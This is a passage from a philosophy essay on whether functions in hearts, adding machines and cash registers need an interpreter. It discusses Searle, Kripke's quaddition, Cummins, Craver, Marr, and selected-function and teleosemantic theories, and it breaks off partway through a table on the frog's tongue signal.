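Step 4 also faces a problem with organisms. Polanyi classed hearts and lungs with machines because they too harness physical processes, and he said that we define organs by what they do to preserve life. He identified DNA as the source of an organism's structure. The chemical forces in the molecule do not determine the order of its bases, much as the chemistry of ink and paper does not determine the order of the words on a page. He set aside the question of how that order arose as irrelevant. But no designer or user was committed to the rules by which a dinosaur's heart worked. Either no standard applied to those hearts until people accepted one, or rules of rightness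 can exist without anyone's commitment to them.

### Searle on the heart

Searle takes the first of these options and holds that every function is relative to observers. He uses the heart as his example because biologists talk as if its function were there to be discovered. His argument has this form.

1. The heart pumps blood, and the movement of the blood helps to keep the animal alive. These are causal facts, and they hold whatever anyone thinks.
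2. To say that pumping is the heart's *function* is to add that a heart can do it well or badly.
3. No causal fact makes an effect a good or a bad one. For that we also need a value, in this case that survival is worth having.
4. Only conscious beings value anything.
5. So the heart has a function only relative to conscious beings.

Searle's examples support the third premise by changing our values while keeping the physiology the same. If we thought that the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, he writes, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. If we valued death above all, we would say that cancer's function is to hasten it. Similarly, we call stones better or worse only when we want to use them for something.

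Searle accepts that biologists discover functions. Once we agree that survival matters, we can discover that hearts serve it by pumping, and anyone who thinks they serve it by thumping is wrong. He distinguishes agentive functions, which come from the uses people make of things, from nonagentive ones, which people assign to natural processes when they explain them. Agentive functions generally depend on continued use, as when a bathtub remains a bathtub because people keep using it as one. Nonagentive functions, such as a liver's, need no continued attention from anyone. Even an agentive function may be unknown to the user, since few drivers could say what a car's drive shaft is for.

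If the first three premises are right, they establish the standard claim. Searle supports them with the example of a safety valve made so badly that it never prevents an explosion. The valve still has the function of preventing explosions, so its function cannot be what it does or can do. Cummins denied that organs have functions they cannot perform, but he made an exception for designed things, so he and Searle could agree about valves and still disagree about hearts.

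The thumping example shows less than it seems to, because imagining people who prize noise changes the goal but not the facts about what serves each goal. In their world, pumping would still keep an animal alive and thumping would not. They might even have a word for organs that have stopped doing what keeps their owners alive. But the example does leave us without a reason to count survival, rather than noise, as the goal that matters. Someone who wants to resist Searle has to find that reason in the animal, and the fact that the animal persists is not enough. Many things, including spinning tops, keep going when we disturb them, and it doesn't follow that they are supposed to. Bronowski's comparison with the stone therefore supports Searle here, though Bronowski aimed it at someone else.

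It is also unclear whose values Searle has in mind. A rat-catcher wants rats dead, but will agree that the function of a rat's heart is to pump blood, and may choose a poison on that basis. Searle allows for something like this when he says that a speaker need not share the goal that a hidden social function serves. *Screwdriver Philosophy* points out that he never gives a full definition of function, and one would help here. If the rat-catcher only has to see that the heart serves the rat's survival, then the heart's function hardly depends on anyone's values and looks like a fact about rats.

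The step to the interpreter claim therefore rests on the fourth premise. Searle supports this premise mainly by appealing to Darwin, who explained the origin of species by blind, purposeless forces. That is a good reason to deny that evolution has a goal, but it does not settle whether the things evolution produces have functions. Theories of selected function try to show that they do by taking the standard from an organ's history.

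Searle adapts an argument from the philosopher G. E. Moore to reply to any theory that defines functions by their causes. Moore argued that for any definition of "good" in natural terms, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Searle asks what is so functional about functions if they are nothing but causes of a certain kind. He argues that the definition either describes causes like any others or relies on an unstated value. But being able to ask a question sensibly does not show that the answer is no. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could sensibly have asked whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it is.

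He offers a further clue, which he calls perhaps decisive. Oars have the function of rowing, and to row is to push against water with a lever that turns on a fixed point. But we would not say that pushing against water in this way is the oars' function. Truths about functions can thus become false when we swap one description of a thing for another, as truths about beliefs can, and Searle takes this to show that functions depend on minds. The same thing happens in cases that have nothing obvious to do with minds. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but it isn't necessary that there are more than seven planets. The clue is consistent with Searle's view but does little to establish it. (Searle also counts computation among the things that are relative to observers.)

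### An adding machine that might not be adding

Kripke's argument comes from his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and philosophers often attribute it to "Kripkenstein" to avoid deciding whose it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail. Imagine a person who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Somebody now asks them for 68 + 57, and they say 125. A sceptic objects that if they want to use "+" as they have always used it, they should say 5. Perhaps what they meant by "+" all along was not addition but a function called quaddition, or quus:

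*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise

Every answer the person has ever given fits both functions. The sceptic asks what makes it true that "+" stood for addition, without doubting that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 or that the person remembers their past answers perfectly. The person can't have given themselves an instruction about 68 and 57, because they had never thought about that pair. They had only "a finite number of examples", as Kripke puts it in a passage quoted in Sider's handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

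Kripke's sceptic rejects the suggestion that a calculator has the rule for addition built into it and that we could find the rule by examining its works. Suppose that a shop's adding machine has so far dealt only with numbers below 57, and that someone now enters 68 + 57. An adding machine should print 125, and a quadding machine, which gives the same answers as an adding machine for the smaller numbers, should print 5. But either kind could be broken, so we can't tell from the printout alone which one the shop has. By opening the case, we would learn only why it printed what it did.

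1. Everything that a machine has done and would do amounts to a finite set of outputs.
2. More than one function fits any finite set of outputs, especially if some of the outputs may be breakdowns.
3. The machine's physical make-up determines which outputs it will produce, but not which of them are breakdowns.
4. So its physical make-up does not settle which function it is supposed to compute.

The first premise is true even of a very capable machine. One that adds two numbers of up to eight digits can accept 10¹⁶ different pairs. Going through them all at a million sums a second would take more than 300 years, but their number is finite. The machine's behaviour on those pairs fits addition, but it also fits a function that matches addition for numbers of up to eight digits and gives 5 whenever a number is longer. Kripke made the same point about people, who can add only a tiny fraction of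 the numbers there are before they die.

Breakdowns matter more in practice. A mechanical adding machine has a part that carries the one when a column reaches ten. If this part snaps off, 68 + 57 comes out as 15, because 8 and 7 leave 5, 6 and 5 leave 1, and the ones that should have been carried are lost. A shopkeeper would send the machine for repair, but a cipher clerk might have found it useful, because cipher clerks used to add without carrying on purpose. Kripke observed that a designer could intend to exploit the melting of wires and the slipping of gears, in which case what one person counts as a malfunction is what another built the machine to do.

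Kripke's sceptic raises a similar objection, using the example of systematic mistakes. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that they mean addition and keep getting it wrong. But we can't say this if they mean whatever function fits their answers, because then their answers are always right. Their dispositions, or how they would respond if asked, determine what they *will* say but don't settle the sceptic's question of what they *ought* to say.

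### Ideal conditions

The obvious reply is to set the breakdowns aside. A glass is fragile even when it is packed in foam that keeps it from breaking, and we can say so without consulting anyone's intentions. Perhaps an adding machine is likewise disposed to give the sum under ideal conditions, with sound parts and enough room for the digits, and a broken carrying mechanism only prevents it from showing that disposition. The machine's function would then be whatever it computes under ideal conditions.

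It is hard to say which conditions are ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that Kripke's sceptic poses about human adders. If we describe the conditions in physical terms, for example by imagining a person with a vastly bigger brain and a much longer life, nobody knows what that person would say when asked for a sum. They might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. If we instead say that conditions are ideal when the person has the means to carry out their intention with respect to large numbers, they will surely give the sum if they intend addition. But whether they intend addition is what is in dispute, so the reply is circular.

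A physical description seems more promising for an adding machine, because we can list the conditions without mentioning addition: all the teeth are whole, the wheels turn freely, and the carrying part is in place. We can then use physics to predict the output, at least for numbers that fit. The list isn't circular, but it doesn't explain why these conditions are the ideal ones. With the carrying part removed, the machine also behaves regularly, computing the cipher clerk's function every time. If we call the shopkeeper's conditions ideal because the machine adds under them, we have assumed that adding is what it is for.

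The comparison with glass doesn't help with this. When we call a glass fragile, we have already decided to talk about breaking, and we don't claim that a glass ought to break. The adding machine has one disposition with the carrying part in place and another without it, and we have to say which is correct, so that the other counts as a failure. Some philosophers still defend dispositional accounts of meaning, so the charge of circularity is still disputed. But it succeeds against anyone who looks only at the machine's present states and what they would lead it to do. It does not rule out an answer that appeals to something else, such as what the factory made the machine to do or, for a heart, what ancestral hearts did.

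### Does an interpreter help?

Kripke's argument supports the standard claim, and it illustrates indeterminacy, where the facts considered fit two functions equally well. Its support for the interpreter claim is weaker than it first seems. We say that the shop's machine adds because its designer meant it to, or because the shopkeeper uses it for sums. But the sceptic's question was originally about people, so the sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition and not quaddition. Writing "this machine adds" on the case doesn't answer the question, because somebody has to understand the word "adds".

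Kripke considers a person who tries to explain what they mean by "adding" in terms of counting. They say that to add *x* and *y*, they count out *x* marbles and *y* marbles, combine the two heaps and count all the marbles. The sceptic replies that perhaps by "count" they have always meant "quount", which agrees with counting until the heap passes a certain size. Any rule we use to interpret another can itself be interpreted in a strange way.

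If Kripke's argument works, it undermines the last step of Searle's and Polanyi's arguments. Searle says that being a screwdriver is relative to observers, but that the observers' attitudes are intrinsic features of the people who have them. Polanyi says that a computing machine needs a mind to complete it, but that the mind needs no further completion. Both stop asking about the standard once they reach a person's understanding. Kripke's sceptic considers a very similar suggestion, that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind that we cannot explain by anything else. He admits that the suggestion may be irrefutable, but calls it desperate. The state would have to fit inside a finite mind and somehow already contain the right answer to every sum.

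The solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual. Members of a community are entitled to say that someone means addition by "+" if, in enough cases, that person's answers agree with their own. The solution gives no further fact that makes this claim true. Nor does it say that the community creates the standard by having the right thing in mind, because the sceptic's question applies to its members too.

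Most people will think that the sceptic has gone too far, and that there is some fact about what the designer of an adding machine meant. They may well be right. If so, some combination of ordinary facts about the designer's brain, history and surroundings is enough to set a standard of correctness, without a second person to interpret the designer. Anyone who accepts this needs a special reason to deny that ordinary facts could also set a standard for what a heart should do.

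## Can a mechanistic explanation include the system's surroundings?

Mechanists can accept that a system's function depends on its context and reply that the context is made of mechanisms too. Physiologists explain the blood, vessels, lungs and nerves around a heart by their parts and activities, just as they explain the heart. So if the parts of the heart do not explain what the heart is for, perhaps the parts of the circulatory system do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes what remains of the mechanist ideal as explaining things by placing them in the causal structure of the world, and that structure extends beyond the heart.

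A mechanist can therefore accept that the function depends on the context, and explain the context too. The claim that the function depends on an outside standard is harder to answer, because a description of the rest of the body would have to provide a measure of success that a description of the heart alone does not.

### Cummins's functional analysis

Many philosophers once thought that we state a thing's function to explain why it is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* traces the modern debate to Ernest Nagel. Nagel held that if the function of chlorophyll is to enable photosynthesis, then plants need chlorophyll to photosynthesise, so we can infer that they have it from the fact that they photosynthesise. Cummins objected that circulation does not require a heart, since surgeons can install an artificial pump. A person with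 a healthy right kidney doesn't need the left one either, but the left one still has the function of cleaning the blood. Even where the inference works, it doesn't explain why the organ is there, just as we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

Cummins reversed the direction of the explanation. In his account, the heart's pumping helps explain how an animal circulates its blood, not why the animal has a heart.

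1. Choose a capacity of a whole system, such as the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen to the tissues.
2. Break it down into simpler capacities, such as pumping blood, conveying it and keeping it flowing one way.
3. Show how these are organised, so that exercising them together amounts to exercising the capacity of the whole.
4. Find the component that has each simpler capacity. Its function, relative to this analysis, is what it contributes.
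5. Analyse the components in the same way, until the remaining capacities follow from general laws of nature.

The last step of a mechanistic explanation has no parts left to divide. Archimedes' principle, for example, explains why some objects rise when released under water from their density, without dividing them into working parts.

An assembly line shows how the method picks out functions. A worker on the line can do many things, but their function there is whatever we cite to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, the same worker may have a different function in making each.

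On this account, nothing has a function on its own, so stating a component's function already involves looking beyond the component. Cummins accepted that even a whole organism has a function only if we are analysing something that contains it, such as a hive or an ecosystem.

### Three descriptions of one heart

In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) thought that Cummins had said too little about organisation. A flow chart can have boxes marked "pump" and "filter" without showing how any component pumps or filters. Craver wanted the analysis to include each component's location, size and shape, and when it acts. The chambers of the heart, for example, have to fill and empty in the right order.

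He then distinguished three ways to describe what a component does. An isolated description covers what it does by itself, a constitutive description covers how its own parts do this, and a contextual description covers what it contributes to a larger mechanism. The table adds etiological explanation, which explains a thing by its past causes.

| Question about the heart | Kind of answer | Answer |
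|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Isolated | It contracts. |
| How does it do that? | Constitutive | Its muscle cells shorten in a coordinated sequence. |
| What does that contribute? | Contextual | It drives blood round the body. |
| How did it come to be there? | Etiological | It grew in the embryo, in a species with a long evolutionary history. |

Contextual descriptions can include more or less of a system's surroundings. The heart can expel blood only if there is blood to expel. It can pump blood around the body only if the vessels form a circuit, and it can distribute oxygen only if the blood contains oxygen. A heart on a laboratory bench may keep contracting for a while, but it does none of these things.

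An ordinary mechanistic explanation of circulation also combines facts about the heart with facts about its surroundings. The average pressure in the arteries is roughly the flow of blood multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. A heart that pumps 70 millilitres per beat at 70 beats a minute produces a flow of about 5 litres a minute, at an average pressure of about 93 millimetres of mercury. If the small arteries narrow enough to raise their resistance by half, the heart has to produce about 140 millimetres to keep up the same flow. This pressure can't be worked out from the heart muscle alone, because it depends on the resistance of the vessels.

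All of these descriptions can be true of a single heartbeat. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, observe that explanations at different levels add to one another, while those at the same level tend to compete. They describe a child who understands the answer to a "why" question but asks the same question again. A child who has been told about muscle cells, for example, may be asking what the squeezing is for.

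A contextual answer shows where the heartbeat fits into a process. It refers to things that happen after the squeeze, but Craver denies that this means the future causes the past. The delivery of oxygen doesn't cause the heartbeat that delivered it, although it can help cause later ones, since the heart's own muscle needs oxygen too.

Scientists look for evidence of a component's contextual role with the same methods they use to study its parts. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, lists the textbook criteria for a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals from one nerve cell to another. The sending cell must make the chemical, store it at the end of its fibre and release enough of it when the cell is active. Applying the chemical artificially must have the same effect on the receiving cell as natural release. Drugs known to imitate or block the transmitter must imitate or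 block that effect, and something must clear the chemical away afterwards. Some known neurotransmitters fail one or more of these tests. None of the criteria concerns the chemical's evolutionary history. Most concern the two cells and the gap between them, so an investigator could know the molecule's complete structure without knowing whether it met the criteria.

### Looking down, around and up

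William Bechtel agrees that mechanists must do more than take things apart, and describes their work as looking down, around and up. Looking down means finding the parts and what they do. Looking around means working out how the parts are organised and affect one another. Looking up means placing the mechanism in its surroundings, which may include a larger mechanism that controls it. In their article on biological clocks, Bechtel and Abrahamsen call these tasks decomposing, recomposing and situating.

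Someone who skips the last task may get the behaviour of the parts wrong. A young adult's heart, cut off from its nerves, beats about 100 times a minute. At rest in the body it beats closer to 70 times, because the vagus nerve slows it down. If blood pressure falls, sensors in the arteries send fewer signals to the brain, which reduces the vagus nerve's slowing effect, and the heart speeds up. A physiologist who had studied only isolated hearts would be wrong about the normal resting rate. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report a similar case in circadian research, where studies of single cells gave only a first approximation to how the body keeps time.

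A published reply, *Comments on William Bechtel's "Looking down, around, and up"* (2009), goes further and suggests that a system's internal organisation may be so tightly linked to its external context that we have to consider them together. The heart's link to the arterial sensors is a mild example. We can still say where the heart ends, but a theory of how its rate changes has to cover the whole loop.

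*Reductive explanation between psychology and neuroscience* (2020) describes "smallism", a reductionist strategy that treats a system's smallest components as the only causal basis of what the system does. The more a scientist has to draw on external factors that vary with context, the less this strategy helps. But Bechtel and Craver can agree with that, because neither of them thinks that mechanistic explanation moves only from a system down to its components.

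### Marr's cash register

In a well-known example, David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, explained a cash register at several levels. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching notes, summarises the example. The register computes sums. It adds the rightmost digits first and carries one to the next column if the result exceeds nine. Wires and transistors perform these steps in an electronic register, while gears did so in an older one.

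The description so far covers what the register computes and how. Marr also asked why it should add the prices rather than multiply them or report the largest. He answered that, in shopping, the total charge should obey four rules. In these rules, *a* ∘ *b* is the total charge on goods priced at *a* and *b*.

1. Buying nothing more leaves the bill as it was: *a* ∘ 0 = *a*.
2. The order of the goods does not matter: *a* ∘ *b* = *b* ∘ *a*.
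3. Nor does sorting them into piles: (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* = *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*).
4. Returning something for a refund cancels its price, so every amount has an opposite that brings the total back to zero.

Marr took these rules to define addition, and concluded that addition is the right thing for a cash register to compute. Strictly, they don't quite define it. The cipher clerks' method of adding without carrying obeys all four, but under that method 68 and 42 make 0, so a customer could take home both items for nothing. To exclude it we need a further rule, that one more penny's worth of goods adds a penny to the bill (*a* ∘ 1 = *a* + 1). Together with rule 3, this gives *a* ∘ (*b* + 1) = (*a* ∘ *b*) + 1. If we start from *a* ∘ 0 = *a* and put in the second item a penny at a time, the total can only be *a* + *b*. (Kripke's sceptic would now ask what the shopkeeper means by "a penny more".)

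None of these rules is about the register. Suppose the shop sells loaves at £2 each and starts offering three for the price of two. Three loaves now cost £4 together but £6 if the customer pays for each separately, so sorting the goods into piles changes the total. A register that only adds will start overcharging customers who buy three loaves together, although its circuits haven't changed.

Marr (1976) wrote in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that the problem determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. According to *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena*, he never gave a systematic account of the computational level, and philosophers have interpreted it in radically different ways. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain that most commentators have discussed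 only what a system computes and neglected why it does so. They argue that in Marr's work on vision, the answer to "why" depends on physical facts about the perceiver's surroundings.

To judge distance with two eyes, for example, the brain has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. A point on an object's surface is in only one place at a time, so each point in one image should have at most one match in the other. Surfaces are also mostly smooth, so neighbouring matches should give similar distances. A matching method that follows these two rules suits our world but would do badly in a world of drifting specks. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, concludes that the "why" explains a computation by showing that relations among the representing cells resemble mathematical relations among things in the outside world.

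It is debatable whether an explanation of this kind is mechanistic. It cites a resemblance between two sets of relations, and a resemblance does not cause anything. But a mechanist could treat it as a contextual explanation, since it places the register in a shop and the visual system in a world of solid objects. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, found no non-mechanistic explanations in psychology, although he thinks other sciences have them. He holds that any explanation must identify something in the world on which the phenomenon depends, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different. Marr's "why" meets this requirement, since we can say how the register would have to change to suit the bread offer.

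The label matters less than the answer's assumption that the task is to find distances. Given that task, facts about surfaces explain why one computation is better than another. But they do not determine that finding distances is the task, just as facts about bread do not determine that a till's job is to charge fairly.

### Where the explanation stops

A mechanist can try to explain the task by looking at what it contributes to a larger system. The visual system finds distances, which helps an animal catch food and avoid cliffs. The heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the tissues, which keeps the animal alive. Such a series has to stop somewhere, and in his 2013 chapter Craver says that the investigator decides where. He calls functional description "ineliminably perspectival" because it ultimately rests on somebody's view of what matters in the system.

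Bechtel had earlier proposed the environment in which a system is adaptive or not as an endpoint that doesn't depend on the investigator. Craver rejected this because doctors also study the mechanisms of heart disease, irregular heartbeats and hardening arteries. These have parts, activities and several levels of organisation, just as circulation does, but nobody would call them adaptive. In the later chapter he makes the same point about oncogenes, genes that contribute to cancer. Calling a gene an oncogene describes what it does in a mechanism, without suggesting that it survived because it causes tumours.

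Dewhurst and Isaac (2020) argue in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* that if functions depend on a perspective, as Craver holds, then the levels of a mechanism do too, because we pick out mechanisms partly by what they do. For example, a valve is one level below the heart when we are explaining circulation. But if we are explaining how a doctor diagnoses a leaking valve, the relevant components include the chest wall, the stethoscope and the doctor's ear, and it is less obvious which of them belong at a higher level.

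An investigator chooses which question to ask about a system, but the answer depends on how the system works. Someone interested in circulation can't make it true that the spleen drives the blood. Craver insists that whether a system behaves in a certain way, and whether a given part makes a difference to that behaviour, are empirical matters. On this view, the investigator's interest in circulation makes the heart's contribution relevant, but the heart would make that contribution anyway.

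Craver's view of standards is much closer to the interpreter claim. He argues that premises about what causes what can't establish what ought to happen unless they already include an "ought". He holds that people who judge that a heart is working well are applying their own preferences and have to defend them. This is close to Searle's position, although Craver reaches it while defending mechanistic explanation. If he is right, enlarging the mechanism explains what the heart contributes but doesn't remove the need for someone to care about that contribution.

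### Heart sounds

Another worry is that the analysis gives things too many functions. The heart's valves make sounds as they close, and a rushing noise between these sounds may mean that a valve is narrow or leaking. Doctors listen for this with stethoscopes, so heart sounds can contribute to health and survival. Cummins credits Frankfurt and Poole with noticing this when they criticised an older theory, which identified an organ's functions with its contributions to health.

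The example is a problem for Cummins too. An analysis of diagnosis meets his three criteria much better than the analysis of a loud noise into smaller ones. Making a thump is simpler than diagnosing a leaking valve and very different in kind, and getting from the thump to the diagnosis takes a complicated arrangement of instruments, training and memory. The analysis of diagnosis is therefore a respectable functional analysis, and it makes noise one of the heart's functions.

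Craver accepts the result. He thinks the claim that the heart is for making noises sounds absurd only until we find a mechanism to which the noises contribute, and he suggests diagnosis or perhaps the development of hearing in the womb. Cummins likewise allowed that heart sounds might have a function in some psychological process. Both can say that the heart has one function in circulation and another in diagnosis, just as the factory worker may have a different function for each product.

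That is consistent, but it leaves out a distinction that biologists often make. Most would say that doctors found a use for heart sounds in the nineteenth century, not that hearts acquired a new function. A causal-role account can rank analyses by how interesting they are or by how many people want them, but it gives no basis for calling pumping the heart's own function and the noise a by-product that doctors later put to use. A mechanist may reply that science doesn't need this distinction to explain how anything works. That seems right about circulation and diagnosis, but it means the account covers only one of the things biologists call a "function".

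### A heart that fails

Suppose a valve leaks, so that 30 of the 70 millilitres the heart pumps out at each beat run back into it. If nothing compensates, the flow to the body falls from about 4.9 litres a minute to 2.8. The mechanism completely explains the drop, and we can use it to identify the valve as the place where this heart differs from others. But, as with the burst boiler, to call the result a failure we have to add that the valve was supposed to stop the blood from running back.

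This brings back the objection about deformed hearts, that a causal role alone can't account for malfunction. Craver discusses a version by the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle, who complained that Cummins's analysis misdescribes broken things because it covers only how a system actually behaves. He answers that we can recognise a broken part by its other features, as we recognise a kidney that has stopped filtering blood by its place in the torso, its shape and its blood vessels. We then give it the function that kidneys have in the circulatory system as that system "generally works", or "preferably works".

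These two options have different problems. A condition can be general without being healthy. In the United States, most people over 65 have high blood pressure, and doctors don't conclude that their arteries are working properly. If an epidemic damaged nearly every heart, damage would become typical, but it would be odd to say that the damaged hearts had stopped malfunctioning. "Preferably" avoids this result but brings back the question of whose preferences count, and according to Craver's perspectivalism, ours do.

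Other philosophers doubt that the choice is so stark. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* argues that the usual case for excluding dysfunction from an analysis like Cummins's is deeply flawed, and that dysfunction has its own explanatory role there. In support of this view, physiologists can use an account of a working heart to find the trouble in a faulty one, much as a mechanic uses a diagram of an engine. But the diagram has to show a working engine, and somebody or something has to determine which engines count as working.

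Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists rely on a notion of normal function that differs from the one Cummins originally defined. She thinks this notion can help explain how bodies operate even if normal functions are selected functions, in which case the standard for a valve would come from what earlier valves did. She grants that such functions do not themselves cause anything. McClamrock also combines the two approaches in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*. He agrees with Cummins that functional analysis aims to explain what a system can do now, but suggests adding a constraint from the history of its parts.

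Mechanists can hardly object to history as such, since they too explain things by tracing their causes back in time. The contractions of ancestral hearts were as physical as those of a living one. Craver objects that a causal history still describes only what happened, and defenders of selected functions have to show how it could determine what a heart is supposed to do.

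## Can evolution, learning or design set the standard without an interpreter?

A heart's history might set a standard for it by explaining why the animal has a heart. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped. Animals whose hearts pumped silently would still have left descendants, while those whose hearts thumped without moving any blood would have died before birth. This causal difference existed long before anyone could prefer pumping to thumping. If it is enough to make pumping the heart's function, then a function can depend on facts outside the heart without depending on an interpreter.

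### Being there because of an effect

The philosopher Larry Wright developed this idea in a 1973 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out his formula, on which the function of *X* is *Z* if and only if:

1. *Z* results from *X*'s being there, and
2. *X* is there because it does *Z*.

Pumping meets both conditions. Thumping results from the heart being there but doesn't explain why the heart is there. Wright wanted the formula to cover artefacts too. A stapler on a pile of letters has the function of holding them down if its owner leaves it there because it holds them down, but not if it just happens to be there.

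Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with reorienting the whole debate and thinks that much of the later work refines his idea, even where the writers deny it. Millikan, who does deny it, objects that Wright's "because" is not about past causes. Wright said that "because *X* does *Z*" does not reduce to "because things like *X* have done *Z*", and she cannot see how a truth about the present could bring about anything else in the present.

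The formula also counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole, and the current stops him from letting go. The current flows through him because he is holding on, and he is holding on because it flows. The formula implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright later required the effect to be a "virtue", which for living things means an adaptive effect. Others replaced "because" with selection, so that an effect counts only if it explains why things of that kind spread or survived, and the man's grip has no such history.

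### What a broken heart is supposed to do

A heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as a result, so it seems to fail Wright's first condition. Neander's 1991 definition avoids the problem by looking at ancestors. It says that the function of a part is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors leave descendants, and so led natural selection to favour the genes that produce the part. A living heart only has to belong to the type, which it can do without being able to pump.

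Millikan's definition is broader. Roughly, something has the proper function of doing *F* if it is a copy of earlier things that did *F* and exists because they did *F*, or if it comes from a device whose function is to get *F* done by making such things. The second condition allows new things to have functions. For example, an octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has shown before, to match a seabed that none has visited. The pattern has the function of hiding the octopus because the mechanism that produced it does.

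It would be circular to count something as a heart because of its function and then get the function from the history of hearts. Neander and Alex Rosenberg reply that we can sort organs by descent, tracing the line of inheritance from ancestral organs to present ones and dividing it where selection for pumping started or stopped. Dividing the line this way also explains how functions lapse. An emu's wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function. "Modern history" versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection. Since "recent" has no sharp limit, some organs will be partway through losing a function.

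History also helps with the problem of specifying ideal conditions, which defeated the attempt to find a standard in an adding machine's dispositions. Millikan points out that every statement of what a thing is disposed to do assumes suitable conditions. A desk lamp lights when someone presses the switch, but not under water, and a mouse called Amos runs from cats, but not without oxygen. Millikan argues that normal conditions for Amos are something like those in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them to survive. They can't be average conditions, because most of the universe is cold and nearly empty. They can't be the conditions most mice are in, because if someone threw every mouse but Amos into outer space, his main disposition under "normal conditions" would be to explode. They also can't be the best conditions for him, because those would include a world without cats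 and a drug against ageing in his water.

A standard of this kind doesn't change when typical performance changes. An epidemic that damaged nearly every heart would not change what earlier hearts did that led to their being copied. Success doesn't even have to be common. Attracting a mate can be what mating displays are for even if most of them fail to attract one.

Searle and Craver would object that causes of this kind still do not imply that anything *ought* to happen. Defenders of selected functions generally agree, since they treat the standard as a description that implies nothing about what anyone should do or want. A tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping the gut, so a hook that slips has malfunctioned, but a doctor has no reason to regret it. This thin standard is still enough to distinguish the canal that fails from the river that merely floods, or the heart that fails from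 one that merely stops making a noise, which is all the standard claim needs. Searle's fourth premise, that only conscious beings value anything, may be true, but it matters here only if a malfunction has to be bad for somebody, and physiologists can identify a malfunction without deciding whether it does.

### From functions to content

Selected functions may also explain how a representation can be wrong. As with the jammed fuel gauge, a state cannot simply be about whatever causes it. If it were, someone who took crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat would be in a state about cats-or-crumpled-paper, and would be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from selected functions, solves it by counting only the causes or conditions that are relevant to the state's function. Godfrey-Smith (1998),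 in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, considers the explanation of error an advantage of these theories over their rivals.

Fred Dretske's version begins with indication. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, in suitable background circumstances, the probability of *C* given *R* is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making bell-pushes out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate a person. Indication therefore can't be false, because a bell that rings for a squirrel doesn't indicate a visitor at all. Dretske added that a state *represents* what it has the function of indicating. It acquires this function when evolution or learning recruits it to control some movement because of what it indicates, and it can then fail to perform the function.

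His test case was an ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the Earth's field and lead the bacterium down into the sediment, away from the oxygen near the surface. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. This counts as a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they performed it perfectly.

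Dretske concluded that nothing about the bacterium's history settled the matter, and turned to learning. A dog can learn to expect its owner from footsteps, the sound of keys or a particular car, and it could always learn more signs. Dretske argued that its state is therefore not about any fixed list of signs, which leaves the owner as the best candidate. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the dog dies. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the period in which a state acquires its content and the start of the period in which it can be wrong. The proposal also seemed to deny definite content to any perception that an animal has from birth. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for all content, but still required it for the kind that explains behaviour.

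To work out what a signal is about, Millikan starts from whatever uses it. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the nearby beavers respond to the splash by diving.

1. Identify the users of the signal, which here are the beavers that dive.
2. Find out how diving at the signal helped earlier beavers, which was by getting them away from danger.
3. Ask what had to be true at the time of the signal for diving to help in that way.

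Diving helped only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. A splash at a floating log is a false alarm. Similarly, the parts of the bacterium that use the magnets' pull need it to point towards less oxygen, whether or not that is also magnetic north. The bar magnet has therefore caused an error.

On this theory, a signal can have content even if it was never reliable. Suppose that ignoring a real danger harms a beaver 100 times as much as diving for nothing. If a proportion *p* of splashes are true alarms, diving is better on average when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is more than about 1 per cent. Selection could therefore favour beavers that dive even if 49 splashes in 50 were false alarms, and the splash would still be about danger. On Dretske's strict definition, such a splash would never have indicated danger, so it could not have acquired the function of indicating it.

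### What is the frog's signal about?

A frog flicks its tongue at anything suitably small and dark that moves past its eyes. In the wild this is usually an insect, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet that an experimenter tosses at it. The signal, or vehicle, is a pattern of activity in the nerves from the eye. The following table shows when the signal would be correct under three proposals about its content.

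| What sets off the signal | Content: "fly" | Content: "food" | Content: "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
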